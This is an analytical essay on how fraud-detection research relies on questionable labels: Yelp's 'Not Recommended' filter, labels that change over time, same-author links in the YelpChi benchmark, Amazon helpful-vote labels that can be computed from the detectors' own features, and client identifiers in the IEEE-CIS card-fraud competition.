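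The best version of this argument is that the features came from a theory of how paid reviewers behave, not from Yelp. A filter that hid reviews at random would not have matched the theory. So Yelp's engineers and the researchers seem to have independently found the same suspicious accounts.

### The circularity objection

Yelp's filter may itself use behaviour. Suppose it marks down authors who write short reviews, even though short reviews are no more likely to be fake than long ones. Length would then be a labelling artefact, like account age in the earlier worked example. A detector that uses length would predict the labels well, and Fisher's test would show a strong association between length and the labels.

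Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that Yelp probably filters by behaviour, mainly because behavioural features predict its verdicts so well. They then use the same success as evidence that the verdicts are right. But the more likely it is that Yelp uses behaviour, the less its agreement with behavioural features is evidence that its verdicts are accurate.

They do address a related worry. They say the five behaviours are "not directly linked with filtering", by which they mean that filtering a review can't change how its author behaved in the past. That rules out an effect of the filter on behaviour, but the objection requires only that behaviour affects the filter, which remains possible.

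The researchers suggest that their detector scored no higher than 86% because outsiders can't see private data available to Yelp, such as IP addresses, mouse movements and clicks, and so can't fully reconstruct its decisions. This explanation correctly treats accuracy as a measure of how much of the filter they had recovered.

The evidence from language is better in principle. If Yelp relies mainly on behaviour, the text is a partly separate source of information, so agreement between the two would be some evidence of fraud. But 68% is weak agreement, and it could arise without any fraud if, for example, newcomers write differently from regulars and Yelp filters newcomers' reviews more often.

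It is also unclear whether the overused words are signs of lying. When the researchers looked for such signs in the Turk fakes, they found mostly general words like "had", "has" and "view", with little sign of pretence. They therefore found more evidence of deception in Yelp's filtered reviews, which may or may not be fake, than in the Turk reviews, which certainly are. The psychology is also disputed. The researchers cite a 2003 study by Newman and colleagues for the claim that liars use more personal pronouns, such as "us". *Data Augmentation for Fake Reviews Detection in Multiple Languages and Multiple Domains* (Liu and Poesio, 2025) cites the same study for the claim that liars avoid the first person.

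Yelp's long use of its filter shows that the filter is useful to Yelp. A review site benefits from hiding unhelpful reviews as well as fake ones, so a filter could be useful to the site and still be a poor source of fraud labels.

The only remaining evidence is that the behaviours themselves are plausible signs of fraud. Posting near-identical reviews, for example, is suspicious regardless of how Yelp treats them. This gives some reason to think that the filter catches fraud, but it doesn't show how often the filter is right. To measure that, researchers would need reference labels, such as a list of accounts known to have taken money for reviews.

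### Features that filtering changes

Mukherjee and colleagues left out several features that would probably have raised their accuracy: account activity, the number of reviews an author had written, friends and fans, usefulness votes, and the share of the author's earlier reviews that Yelp had filtered. They argued that using these features would be unfair because filtering affects them. Few people see a filtered review, so it gets fewer votes and its author gains fewer friends and fans. A spammer who notices the filtering may abandon the account, which keeps its review count low.

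The votes on an old review cause label leakage because they partly reveal Yelp's decision. A newly posted review has no votes, whether it is honest or fake.

The five features they kept are safer, because filtering can't change what an author has already done. They aren't completely safe, because filtering can cut short the record from which researchers calculate them. An author who gives up after one filtered review, for example, never posts six in a day or repeats earlier text.

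Later work has not always been so careful. Kumar (2018), in *Fake Review Detection Using Behavioral and Contextual Features*, lists review counts, friend counts and votes among the attributes researchers use to derive features for detectors. Richards, Dabhi and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Data Analysis and Machine Learning to Authenticate Yelp Reviews*, look for patterns in user metadata, which commonly includes such counts. Yao, Angelov and colleagues (2018), in *Yelp's Review Filtering Algorithm*, predicted Yelp's verdicts with 78% accuracy and found that patterns and frequency of platform use had a strong influence. They set out to describe the filter, so the circularity objection doesn't apply. The direction of causation is still unclear, though, because people whose reviews are filtered may use Yelp less as a result.

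### Which reviewers Yelp filters

An independent study supports the idea that Yelp judges the reviewer more than the review. Kamerer (2014), in *Understanding the Yelp review filter*, compared visible and filtered reviews of restaurants and religious organisations. Characteristics of the reviewer strongly predicted filtering, while those of the review were unrelated to it. Yelp was much more likely to filter reviews from occasional, isolated reviewers than from prolific ones with many connections on the site. Kamerer told Di Vito (2014), in *Researching Yelp*, that word clouds of the two groups looked very similar and that a search for trigger words had found none. The only difference in the text was that visible reviews were a little longer.

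MarTech's *Yelp More Likely To Filter Extreme Reviews & New Accounts* describes another study with similar results. Yelp had filtered more than 70% of reviews from accounts that had written only one. The more reviews an account had written, the less likely Yelp was to filter them. Yelp was also 41 percentage points more likely to filter reviews from users without a profile image.

An honest customer who joins Yelp to praise a favourite restaurant fits this description, with one review, no friends and no photo. So does a throwaway account that a fraudster has just opened. These studies can't show which is more common among filtered reviews, because they have no true labels. Kamerer's result on social connections also has the problem that Mukherjee and colleagues identified, since filtering may partly explain why those reviewers have so few connections.

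The occasional reviewer is hard to reconcile with the spammer of the 2013 study, who posts six or more reviews in a day. The 2013 collection had 8,033 reviewers with filtered reviews. If three-quarters of them wrote at least six reviews each, they wrote over 36,000 in total. But the collection contains 64,195 reviews, and the other 32,684 reviewers wrote at least one each, which leaves at most about 31,500. The three-quarters figure must therefore include reviews of businesses outside the collection. Even then, the two descriptions of a typical filtered reviewer are very different, and a detector that learned one could do poorly on data that fits the other.

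Researchers also disagree about whether a review's content affects Yelp's decision to recommend it. Yao and colleagues found that Yelp was most likely to recommend positive reviews with a few moderately complex sentences, substantial detail and some variety of sentiment, whereas Kamerer found no effect of the review itself. Content probably has some influence, since words alone predicted Yelp's decisions better than chance in 2013.

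### Language models trained on Yelp's verdicts

Recent detectors replace word counts with language models pretrained on large amounts of text. Their scores against Yelp's labels vary widely. *Integrating transformer-based credibility signals into neural collaborative filtering for fake review-aware recommendation* compares seven detectors on the YelpChi collection. AUC rose from 0.835 for a simple word-frequency model to 0.932 for DeBERTa-v3, a language model. If Yelp mostly judges the reviewer, as Kamerer's study suggests, a likely reason for the high scores is that a review's wording reveals something about its author.

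Liu and Poesio had less success training RoBERTa, another language model, on Yelp reviews. It reached 73% accuracy and an F1 of 0.52. Their precision and recall figures imply that about a third of the test reviews were filtered, so labeling every review genuine would have been about 67% accurate.

They then enlarged the training data with artificial reviews. A text generator received the first and last sentences of a real review and filled in the middle. When they gave each artificial review the label of the real review it came from, accuracy rose to 79% and F1 to 0.62. When they labelled every artificial review fake, recall fell to 5%.

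The second labelling was in one sense correct, because a machine can't eat at a restaurant and so can't review it honestly. But the detector trained on labels that followed Yelp's verdicts did better on the test, probably because the second detector learned to recognise machine-written text, which is fake but isn't the kind of fake that Yelp's labels mark in this dataset. The gain from inherited labels may also be overstated. In the matching experiment on Chinese reviews, whose settings the Yelp experiment followed, the generator was trained on the whole dataset, including the test reviews.

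Kostin and colleagues mixed two meanings of "fake" in one training set by combining the 1,600-review collection that includes the Turk fakes with restaurant reviews labelled by Yelp's filter. Their RoBERTa classifier reached an F1 of 0.69 on held-out reviews from this mixture. A larger language model makes the final decision in uncertain cases. Its input includes the three most similar reviews from a store of filter-labelled reviews, and the share of the 20 most similar that are labelled fake.

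The researchers present the neighbours as evidence that a human moderator can check, and the larger model cited them in every explanation it gave for familiar reviews. In one of the researchers' examples, the model called a restaurant review genuine partly because only two of its 20 neighbours were fake. But 14% of the whole store counts as fake, so 20 reviews picked at random would include about three fakes. In another example, the model cited the absence of fakes among a book review's 20 neighbours as a sign that it was genuine, although the store contained only restaurant and hotel reviews. Both verdicts were correct, but the neighbours gave them almost no support. Hiding the neighbours from the model lowered its accuracy on familiar reviews only from 82.4% to 82.3%.

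Şenol, Agrawal and Liu (2025), in *Domain Knowledge-Enhanced LLMs for Fraud and Concept Drift Detection*, had a language model read labelled Yelp reviews and describe what the ones marked fake had in common. They then added these descriptions to the prompts of four models. Claude's accuracy rose from 87% to 95% and DeepSeek's from 56% to 90%, while ChatGPT and LLaMA stayed below 60%. Calling every review genuine would have been 75% accurate.

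The paper doesn't explain who labeled 5,000 of its 20,000 reviews as fake. If Yelp's filter did, the list of patterns describes the filter. The patterns include vague praise, missing details and mixed sentiment, such as "Great food but terrible experience", which many honest customers could have written.

Detectors trained on Yelp's labels also affect research on other subjects. *Analyzing Patient Complaints in Web-Based Reviews of Private Hospitals in Selangor, Malaysia* studied what patients complain about online. To remove fake hospital reviews before the analysis, the researchers used a classifier they had trained on three-word phrases from Yelp reviews. It matched Yelp's labels 88% of the time. If the classifier had learned that brief, plain reviews are suspicious, it would have thrown out real patients' complaints.

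## Yelp labels follow the author and change over time

Yelp has never defined "Not Recommended" as "fake", which limits the use of its labels as fraud labels. Amos and colleagues list Yelp's four considerations for not recommending a review: conflicts of interest, solicited reviews, reliability and usefulness. A review can fail on any of them and still be an honest account of a real visit.

### What "Not Recommended" covers

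Yelp's label mixes fraud with several other things, and it doesn't record which ground applied to a review. An owner's cousin may really have enjoyed the meal but still has a conflict of interest. A patient's truthful review is solicited if the dentist asked for it. A first-time reviewer gives Yelp little evidence of reliability, and "Great tacos, thanks" does little to help someone choose a restaurant. Paid fakes can fall under the same headings.

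Yelp (2026) uses similar wording in its latest annual review, which says its software recommends the most useful or reliable reviews based on "hundreds of signals of quality, reliability, and user activity on Yelp". The software tends not to recommend reviews by people with ties to the business, likely competitors, or customers who were asked for a review. In 2025, Yelp changed the software to catch more reviews with too little detail.

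Mukherjee and colleagues could only infer that Yelp filtered reviews by behaviour, but Yelp now says that it uses user activity. This strengthens the circularity objection to their study, although it doesn't prove that the 2012 software worked the same way.

Yelp also publishes what happens to the reviews it receives each year. The percentages below come from its reports for 2024 and 2025.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
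|---|---|---|
| Reviews contributed | 21 million | 22 million |
| Recommended | 78% | 70% |
| Not recommended | 18% | 17% |
| Removed by Yelp's staff | 3% | 11% |
| Removed by the reviewer | 2% | 2% |

The removed reviews are separate from the "Not Recommended" ones. Yelp's staff remove a review when they decide it breaks the site's rules or when they close its author's account. Account closures probably account for much of the jump from 3% to 11%. They more than doubled to over 1.3 million in 2025, mainly because of a wave of airline phone-support scams.

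Some of the reviews that Yelp is most certain are fake never enter the group that researchers label fake. Singhal, Pacheco and colleagues (2023) relied on this in *Auditing Yelp's Business Ranking and Review Recommendation Through the Lens of Fairness*. They collected 178,747 "Not Recommended" reviews, left out the section for reviews that violated Yelp's guidelines, and treated their collection as free of the fakes that Yelp had detected, though not of those it had missed. Fraud researchers, by contrast, label every "Not Recommended" review fake.

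Removal wouldn't be a reliable label for fraud either, because Yelp also removes threats, hate speech and reviews from people who are angry about something they saw in the news. Its rules also forbid reviews written with AI tools, so a real customer who used a chatbot to describe a real dinner would break them. In 2025, Yelp's systems filtered out nearly half a million reviews that looked machine-written.

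### Eight years of changed labels

A review's label can also change after a researcher has downloaded it. Yelp says reviews may move between the two groups as its software gathers more information about the reviewer and the business. Amos and colleagues measured how often this happens. In 2020 they re-downloaded the reviews of the businesses that Mukherjee and colleagues had crawled in 2012. They also downloaded reviews of 5,773 Chicago-area businesses eight times over eleven months, and sampled businesses across the United States in four monthly crawls.

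Yelp gave the researchers no permanent identifier for reviews, so they treated reviews with the same text in different crawls as one review. They discarded any text that appeared twice within a crawl, which removed 0.04% of the reviews in the Chicago data. This method can't follow a review after its author edits it, but it ensures that the text was the same before and after every label change.

For the reviews present in both 2012 and 2020, Amos and colleagues report these counts:

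| | Recommended in 2012 | Not recommended in 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended in 2020 | 56,048 | 3,566 |
| Not recommended in 2020 | 2,249 | 5,059 |

The two sets of labels agree on 61,107 of 66,922 reviews, or 91.3%. That sounds reassuring, but most of the agreement comes from the large number of reviews that Yelp recommends in any year. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

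κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

Yelp recommended 87.1% of these reviews in 2012 and 89.1% in 2020. Two unrelated sets of labels with those rates would agree on 79.0% of the reviews, but the 2012 and 2020 labels agree on 91.3%. Kappa is therefore (0.913 − 0.790) / (1 − 0.790), or about 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

Yelp reversed its decisions more often on hidden reviews, the class that matters for fraud detection, than on recommended ones. By 2020, it had recommended 41.3% of the reviews it hid in 2012 and hidden only 3.9% of those it recommended that year. A researcher who labeled the hidden reviews fake in 2012 would have had to withdraw those labels for the reviews Yelp later recommended.

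Neither the 2012 labels nor the 2020 labels can be treated as ground truth. Yelp had eight more years of evidence by 2020, but it may also have changed its software or its idea of a useful review, and a fraudster who kept an account active for years might have earned Yelp's trust. If the 2012 labels were right, 31% of the reviews hidden in 2020 would be wrongly labelled.

If the labels mean "fake" and "genuine", each of the 5,815 reviews in the table that changed groups had a wrong label in one of the two years, because a review with unchanged text doesn't turn from fake to genuine. The error rates of the two snapshots must therefore add up to at least 8.7%. The table doesn't give an upper limit, because Yelp can mislabel the same review in both years.

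In the eight Chicago crawls, about 0.9% of nearly 1.4 million reviews changed labels within eleven months. Most changed once, but 1,079 changed twice, and a few changed five times. Of those that changed twice, 706 went from recommended to hidden and back, so comparing only their first and last labels would show no change. Amos and colleagues conclude that the changes don't always make the labels more accurate.

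The date of a crawl can matter more than these rates suggest. In the third Chicago crawl, which coincided with a major update to Yelp's software, about 85,000 reviews appeared as both recommended and hidden. The researchers counted them as recommended, their label in the crawls before and after. Counting them as hidden would have multiplied the number of double changes by about 80.

Among reviews hidden in 2012, recent ones were also more likely than older ones to be recommended by 2020. Amos and colleagues infer that Yelp tends to hide new reviews first and correct itself later, although they also suggest that older fakes may have been cruder and easier to classify. If they are right about the delay, a dataset full of recent reviews will mislabel more honest newcomers as "fake" than one collected from the same businesses years later. The median business had 12.2% of its reviews hidden in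 2012 and 11.5% in 2020, even though many of the hidden reviews were different, so this problem can't be detected from the overall rate.

### One verdict for an author's reviews

When Yelp reclassifies a review, it usually treats the author's other reviews the same way. Amos and colleagues found 1,175 cases in which Yelp reclassified a review by an author who had written several. In 924 of them, or 79%, all of that author's reviews were in the same group afterwards.

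They also compared an author's reviews in pairs. On average, 95.1% of an author's pairs matched for recommended reviews and 94.7% for hidden ones. The rate for hidden reviews is remarkable because only about 11% of the Chicago reviews are hidden, so labels unrelated to the author would match far less often. A high rate for recommended reviews would be expected anyway, since Yelp recommends about 89% of the Chicago reviews.

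These authors may not be typical. Yelp's pages used different author identifiers for recommended and hidden reviews, and the researchers could link the two only for authors with a review that had moved between the groups. The figures therefore exclude authors whose reviews never moved, who could be more or less consistent.

Two users' histories suggest that some labels change because the author's account changes, even though the review stays the same. One user with about 400 friends but a single review posted a two-star review in October 2020. Yelp hid it through four crawls, then recommended it in the next four, after the user had posted three more reviews. Another user's 2013 review became recommended several crawls after that user had posted two new ones.

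Account activity doesn't explain every label change. Yelp recommended two reviews, from 2012 and 2017, in the first four crawls and hid them in the last four, with no visible change to either account. It also hid 18 reviews by one author for a time and then restored them. Amos and colleagues point out that Yelp may have temporarily silenced a legitimate reviewer, or it may now be showing its users 18 bad reviews.

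Singhal and colleagues found that labels also depended on the author in a separate collection of 886,405 reviews. The median hidden review came from someone with two reviews and no friends on the site, and the median recommended review came from someone with 24 reviews and 21 friends. They estimated how review and friend counts relate to the odds of being recommended, controlling for the review's length, spelling mistakes, sentiment and similarity to known fakes. In the quarter of the data with the least active authors, each additional review by the author nearly doubled the odds. In the next quarter, it raised the odds by 16%, and among the most active authors it made no difference.

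Filtering may itself be part of the cause, as with Kamerer's similar result. But the pattern fits the before-and-after histories, in which the new reviews appeared before Yelp changed its labels.

Singhal and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on another collection of labelled fakes to estimate how closely each Yelp review resembled known fakes. It rated almost all of the reviews as unlikely to be fake. This is weak evidence that the hidden reviews are honest, since detectors trained on Mechanical Turk fakes had also missed most of Yelp's filtered reviews. But even after the researchers allowed for the author's activity, Yelp was less likely to recommend reviews that the classifier scored as more similar to known fakes. Yelp's labels therefore probably carry some information about fraud beyond how active the author is.

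Labels also vary with the reviewed business's location. Amos and colleagues divided American postal areas into five groups by household income and, separately, by population density. The median business had 87% of its reviews recommended in the highest-income group and 78% in the middle-income group. The median ranged from 80% in the least dense areas to 86% in the densest. Labels also changed more often in poorer and less dense areas. The second-lowest density group had unusually many changes, and the second-lowest income group had unusually few.

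Such differences could reflect more fraud in some areas, or software that works better in some areas than in others. Businesses in low-income and sparsely populated areas also have fewer reviews, which gives Yelp less information to work with. If fraud is equally common everywhere, the differences between areas come from how Yelp labels reviews.

### Same-user links in the YelpChi benchmark

Many recent detectors never see an author's name but do see which reviews share an author. They work on a version of YelpChi, the benchmark that Zuo and colleagues used, in which every review is a point in a network and links connect related reviews. Researchers have drawn three kinds of link:

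| Link | What the two reviews share | Number of links |
|---|---|---|
| R-U-R | The same user wrote both | 49,315 |
| R-T-R | The same business and the same month | 573,616 |
| R-S-R | The same business and the same star rating | 3,402,743 |

YelpChi derives from the 2012 crawl, so it uses labels that Yelp later revised. Zuo and colleagues' detector caught 83% of the benchmark's hidden reviews. If Yelp revised those reviews' labels at the same rate as the others from 2012, only 59% of them were still hidden in 2020. At least 24% of the hidden reviews would then have been both flagged by the detector and later recommended by Yelp, which is nearly three in ten of the detector's successful detections.

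The same-user links add a second problem because they can restore a feature that Mukherjee and colleagues deliberately left out, the share of an author's earlier reviews that Yelp had filtered.

Here is how much it could be worth. Suppose 1,000 authors have each written two reviews, and Yelp hides 14.5% of the reviews, as in YelpChi, mostly by author:

| Yelp's decision on the author's two reviews | Authors | Hidden reviews | Recommended reviews |
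|---|---|---|---|
| Hides both | 135 | 270 | 0 |
| Hides one | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Recommends both | 845 | 0 | 1,690 |
| Total | 1,000 | 290 | 1,710 |

A detector that gives each review the label of its author's other review catches 270 of the 290 hidden reviews (93%) and wrongly flags 20 of the 1,710 recommended ones (1.2%). Its AUC against Yelp's labels is 0.96, although it doesn't use any review's words, rating or date.

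In a real experiment, the detector has the other review's label only if that review is in the training set, where Zuo and colleagues put a random 40% of the reviews. If the detector gives a middling score whenever the other review isn't there, its AUC drops to 0.79, which is still high for a rule that doesn't use the reviews' content. The task is easier when an author has written more reviews. For an author with five, the chance that at least one of the other four is in the training set is 1 − 0.6⁴, or 87%.

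A network can benefit from the other review's label even when that label isn't an input. Zuo and colleagues' network describes each review by combining its numerical features with the average of its neighbours' features, then repeats the step. If the same person wrote reviews A and B and no others, A's description includes B's features and B's includes A's, so the two descriptions are similar. When the network learns from the training label that B is "fraud", it also learns to label similar reviews, such as A, as fraud.

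Whether this counts as label leakage depends on the order of the reviews. When a site judges a new review, it already has its verdicts on the author's earlier ones, so a detector may legitimately use them. But a random split also lets the detector label earlier reviews using later ones, which didn't exist when the earlier reviews appeared.

Zuo and colleagues tested each kind of link on its own. Same-user links ranked best, with an AUC of about 0.89 (implied by the average they report for the three kinds), followed by shared ratings at 0.87 and shared months at 0.85. All three together gave 0.92. Same-user links make up only 1.2% of all links, so each one helps the ranking far more than a link of either other kind.

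The same-author link's lead over the other links is small, though, and it doesn't prove that the detector copies labels from one review to the next. Each version also used the review's own features, which must account for much of its score. Running the detector with only the other two kinds of link would measure the contribution of authorship more directly, as would a split that keeps all of each author's reviews together in either the training set or the test set.

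The copying rule also has fewer links to use in real data than in the example. The 2013 study counted 9,170 filtered reviews by 8,033 authors. At least 6,896 of those authors must have had only one filtered review in the collection, so about three-quarters of the filtered reviews had no other filtered review by the same author to copy from. But the absence of links can also help predict the label, because a review with no same-user links comes from someone who reviewed only one business in the benchmark, and Yelp tends to hide reviews by people who write few.

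### Fraudsters who write several fakes

Labels may follow the author because fraud does too. Someone who sells reviews will usually sell more than one, so a site that catches one fake has good reason to suspect the author's other reviews. Yelp's staff act on this reasoning. In 2025 they closed nearly 2,000 accounts linked to groups that trade reviews or to other suspicious activity. If so, the links between an author's reviews are useful evidence of fraud, and a detector that ignored them would be worse.

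The example with 1,000 authors is compatible with either explanation. If the 135 authors with two hidden reviews are all paid fraudsters and everyone else is honest, the copying rule flags every fake review and only 20 of the 1,730 genuine ones, for an AUC of 0.99 against the true labels. If Yelp instead hides reviews because their authors are new, and 10% of the reviews in every row of the table are fake, that AUC is 0.50. The rule's benchmark score is the same in both cases because Yelp's labels are the same.

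The crawls by Amos and colleagues don't settle the matter either. An author's labels would change together if the filter's decisions were based on how active people are, but also if a good fraud filter had new information about the author. Even the user whose old review became visible after three new ones fits both explanations. The new reviews couldn't change whether the October visit was real, but they may have been reasonable evidence that the account belonged to an ordinary customer.

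The innocent explanation works best for accounts that exist only to post fakes. Amos and colleagues also list hijacked accounts, payments to real users for favourable reviews, and reviews written for friends or against competitors. In these cases, an account with a long honest history may contain one dishonest review. A filter that works at the author level will tend to recommend or hide all of the account's reviews together, which makes some of the labels wrong.

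A detector trained on Yelp's labels gets few examples of authors who write both honest and fake reviews, and some of those are mislabelled. It can learn to recognise accounts that Yelp distrusts, some of which are fraudulent. But it is unlikely to learn to spot a single fake review that a restaurant bought from a trusted reviewer, which may be the kind of fake that restaurants would pay most for.

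## Labels that can be computed from the detector's own inputs

Yelp keeps the details of its filter secret, so a detector trained on Yelp's labels can only approximate it. Some other fraud datasets have labels that follow a short, published rule. If a detector's inputs include the quantities in that rule, it can calculate the labels without learning anything about fraud.

Suppose a researcher labels users fraudulent when some quantity g, calculated from their records, falls below a cutoff. If g is one of the inputs x or can be calculated from them, then f(x), the chance of a fraud label, is always 0 or 1. A detector that checks whether g is below the cutoff matches every test label, however weakly g is related to fraud.

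### The Amazon helpful-vote benchmark

Researchers who study fraud in networks often test their detectors on YelpChi and on a set of 11,944 Amazon users who reviewed musical instruments. In *Enhancing Graph Neural Network-based Fraud Detectors against Camouflaged Fraudsters*, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2020) labelled these users benign if more than 80% of their helpfulness votes from readers were positive, and fraudulent if less than 20% were. The *FraudAmazonDataset* documentation for DGL, a software library that distributes the data, lists 7,818 benign users, 821 fraudulent ones and 3,305 with no label.

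Dou and colleagues took their 25 features for each user from *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020). Many of these features describe ratings and timing, such as the number of days between a user's first and last rating. Others describe votes, including a user's total helpful and unhelpful votes and their ratio, mean, median, minimum and maximum. The features therefore include both the vote counts used to compute the label and the ratio itself.

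A hypothetical user with three reviews shows how many routes lead back to the label:

| | Review 1 | Review 2 | Review 3 | Total | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful votes | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Unhelpful votes | 4 | 3 | 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 |

One vote in ten is helpful, so the rule labels this user fraudulent. A detector without the ratio could calculate it from the totals. A detector without the totals could use the means, because the number of reviews cancels out. If H and U are the totals and n is the number of reviews, then

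H / (H + U) = (H/n) / (H/n + U/n)

Deleting the ratio column would therefore not remove the leak. Even the medians allow a good guess at the ratio, and a guess is often enough because the rule doesn't label users whose share of helpful votes is between 20% and 80%. Any cutoff in that gap, such as having more unhelpful votes than helpful ones, separates the two classes perfectly.

### How well simple models do on the Amazon data

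If the inputs nearly contain the label, a detector shouldn't need the links between users. *GADBench* (Tang, Hua and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on ten datasets, including Amazon and YelpChi. It reported average precision, which is high when the detector ranks fraud-labelled cases above the rest. A perfect ranking scores 100, and a random one scores about the percentage of cases labelled as fraud, which is 9.5 for Amazon and 14.5 for YelpChi.

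| Detector | Uses links | Amazon | YelpChi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | No | 87.3 | 47.7 |
| XGBoost, which combines many decision trees | No | 91.9 | 84.0 |
| BWGNN, the best graph network on Amazon | Yes | 91.5 | 61.5 |
| XGBoost with neighbours' features added | Yes | 93.3 | 91.1 |

XGBoost beat every graph network on the Amazon data without using any links. That alone isn't evidence of a leak, since XGBoost also beat BWGNN on YelpChi. Tang and colleagues suggest that tree-based models better handle mixed features and fraud cases scattered in small clusters.

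The plain neural network came within about four points of BWGNN on Amazon but trailed it by 14 on YelpChi. *Dynamic Relation-Attentive Graph Neural Networks for Fraud Detection* (Kim, Choi and Whang, 2023) reports an AUC of 0.970 on Amazon for both a plain network and its graph network. On YelpChi, the graph network led by 0.923 to 0.849. In *Grad* (2025), a plain network also did better on Amazon than on YelpChi, scoring 97 and 82 by one measure and 87 and 31 by another.

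The Amazon labels are also easy to learn from very few examples. Kim and colleagues trained the plain network on 1% of the Amazon users, about 98 people, of whom about eight had the fraud label, and its AUC was 0.91. When they trained it on 1% of YelpChi, about 460 reviews, the AUC was 0.73. Tang and colleagues trained their best tree model on 100 labelled cases from each dataset, 20 of them fraud, and its average precision was 84 on Amazon and 25 on YelpChi.

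Dou and colleagues found something similar in 2020. The part of their detector that judged users by features alone did about as well as the full network on Amazon, though not on YelpChi. They explained that the input features "provide enough information to discriminate fraudsters", but didn't consider that the label might be computable from those features.

XGBoost's score of 91.9 is a good reason to doubt that the leak is complete. If the exact ratio were a column in the released data, a tree with a single split would rank every labelled user correctly, and XGBoost would score 100. Kim and colleagues name the ratio of helpful votes among the benchmark's features. But the items on Zhang and colleagues' list come to about 36 numbers if each is counted separately, and the benchmark has 25, so its makers must have dropped or combined some. They may also have rescaled the columns, or counted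 the votes for the features and the labels over different sets of reviews. In any of these cases, the other vote columns could still reveal a great deal about the labels.

The high scores may also arise because unpopular reviewers behave differently. For instance, someone who only gives one-star ratings may annoy readers, and a detector could learn that from the ratings without any vote column. Retraining without the vote columns would show how much they contribute. Until someone does this, it is reasonable to suspect a large leak but not to estimate its size.

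Results on Zhang and colleagues' own Amazon data, which covers films and television, add to the suspicion. They also took their labels from votes, and their detector starts from the full list of features, including the vote features. It reached an F1 of 0.98, while an earlier method that used only the ratings reached 0.56. The two methods differ in many other ways, so the gap can't all be attributed to the vote features.

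Kim and colleagues did find and fix another leak. They kept all 25 features but removed 2,104 users whose features duplicated someone else's, because a detector could memorise a user in the training set and then be tested on the duplicate.

### Unhelpful reviewers presented as fraudsters

If a developer deleted every vote column, the detector would have to predict from other evidence whether readers liked a user's reviews, which is a real task but a different one from finding fraud.

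Votes have some merit as fraud labels because they don't depend on a platform's filter and they come from people, some of whom own the product and can recognise a false claim about it. But readers also vote down reviews that are short, badly written or hostile to a product they like.

The number of votes matters too. Zhang and colleagues labelled only users with at least 20 votes, counting them as benign if more than 70% of their votes were helpful and fraudulent if fewer than 30% were. Dou and colleagues mention no minimum in their rule for the musical-instrument reviewers. If half of all readers find an honest reviewer's reviews helpful, the chance that the reviewer falls below 20% helpful is one half after one vote, 3% after five votes and 0.1% after 20. Without a minimum, some users could get the fraud label because of a single unhelpful vote.

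Researchers who study helpfulness itself use the same kind of data more cautiously. *Review Helpfulness Assessment based on Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) labels an Amazon review helpful if more than half of its votes are helpful, and unhelpful otherwise. It excludes reviews with fewer than six votes because their vote ratios may be biased, and it doesn't call unhelpful reviews fraudulent.

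Most recent fraud papers treat the Amazon labels as fraud labels. Zuo and colleagues call users with under 20% helpful votes "fraudulent accounts" and use the dataset's 25 features. *Beyond Sparse Supervision* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents its detector as an answer to the shortage of "verified fraudulent labels" in transaction networks, but one of its three public benchmarks is the Amazon data, where nobody verified that any user was a fraudster.

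The clearest case is *Autonomous Chain-of-Thought Distillation for Graph-Based Fraud Detection* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026). Two of its three datasets contain Amazon reviews of streaming video and digital music, labelled helpful or unhelpful. The researchers prompt a large language model to reason step by step about a review and related ones, look for signs of "unhelpfulness", and judge the review helpful or unhelpful. They count the reasoning as correct if the verdict matches the label, then train a smaller model to imitate correct reasoning and avoid incorrect reasoning.

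This design largely avoids the leak, because the models take text as input instead of vote counts. But the smaller model learns to explain why readers would dislike a review, so a well-written fake should pass. Li and colleagues' third dataset is better evidence about fraud, because it records real abuse of promotional offers at ByteDance. Their detector outperformed the others by an especially large margin on that dataset.

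### The client identifier in the IEEE-CIS card data

Payment data can contain a subtler version of the problem, in which the inputs reveal which cases share a label but don't contain the label itself. The best-known example comes from a 2019 competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts predictive modelling contests. The contest is named after the IEEE Computational Intelligence Society (IEEE-CIS), and the payment company Vesta supplied the data. The labelled part has 590,540 online card payments, of which 20,663 (3.5%) are marked as fraud.

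The data doesn't identify the customers. One column, card1, describes the card and has 13,553 different values. *Synthetic Tabular Generators Fail to Preserve Behavioral Fraud Patterns* (2026) treats each value as one card. In the earliest 80% of the payments, the median number of payments per value is four, which is plausible for a single card, but one value has 14,932 payments, too many to plausibly come from one card.

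NVIDIA's *Leveraging Machine Learning to Detect Fraud* describes how the winning team, which included an NVIDIA employee, worked out a finer identifier. They combined card1 with the billing area and a date. To get the date, they subtracted a column called D1, which counts days, from the day of the payment. If D1 counts from a fixed event, such as a card's first use, this date is the same for all of a client's payments. For example, a payment on day 100 with a D1 of 40 and a payment on day 130 with a D1 of 70 both give day 60. Payments with the same card1, billing area and date probably come from the same client.

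The team first used the identifier to add features that summarise each client's payments, such as the mean and spread of the amounts. With training on the first three-quarters of the labelled data and testing on the rest, adding these features raised AUC from 0.9363 to 0.9472. The team left the identifier itself out of training to avoid overfitting, presumably because a model could have memorised which clients had fraud labels.

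For its final submission, the winning team combined three tree-based models and replaced each prediction with the average prediction for that client. The submission had an AUC of 0.9459 on the hidden test data.

Averaging a client's scores helps only if the client's payments tend to share a label. Suppose a detector scores a client's four payments 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, for an average of 0.4. If all four are labeled fraud, averaging raises the scores of three payments the detector would have missed, putting them above most genuine payments. If only the first is labeled fraud, averaging hurts, because it lowers that payment's score and raises the scores of three genuine ones. The team's choice to average suggests that a client's payments in this data often share a label, although NVIDIA doesn't report how much averaging helped.

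There are two likely reasons why a client's payments would share a label. Thieves may have used the same card repeatedly, or someone preparing the data may have marked the client's other payments as fraud after a chargeback on one. In the second case, a detector that recognises the client is using information that the labelling rule also used. NVIDIA's account doesn't explain how Vesta assigned the labels, so we can't tell from it which reason is right.

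### Stolen cards are reused

The first explanation is certainly partly true. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) uses data on 900 million card transactions, about 122,000 of them fraudulent. The researchers appear to have kept every card with a fraud on it, plus some others for comparison, about 72,000 cards in all. If so, the defrauded cards had at least 1.7 fraudulent payments each on average. NVIDIA also notes that frauds in the IEEE-CIS data tend to occur close together in time, as they would if thieves spent quickly before the bank cancelled the card.

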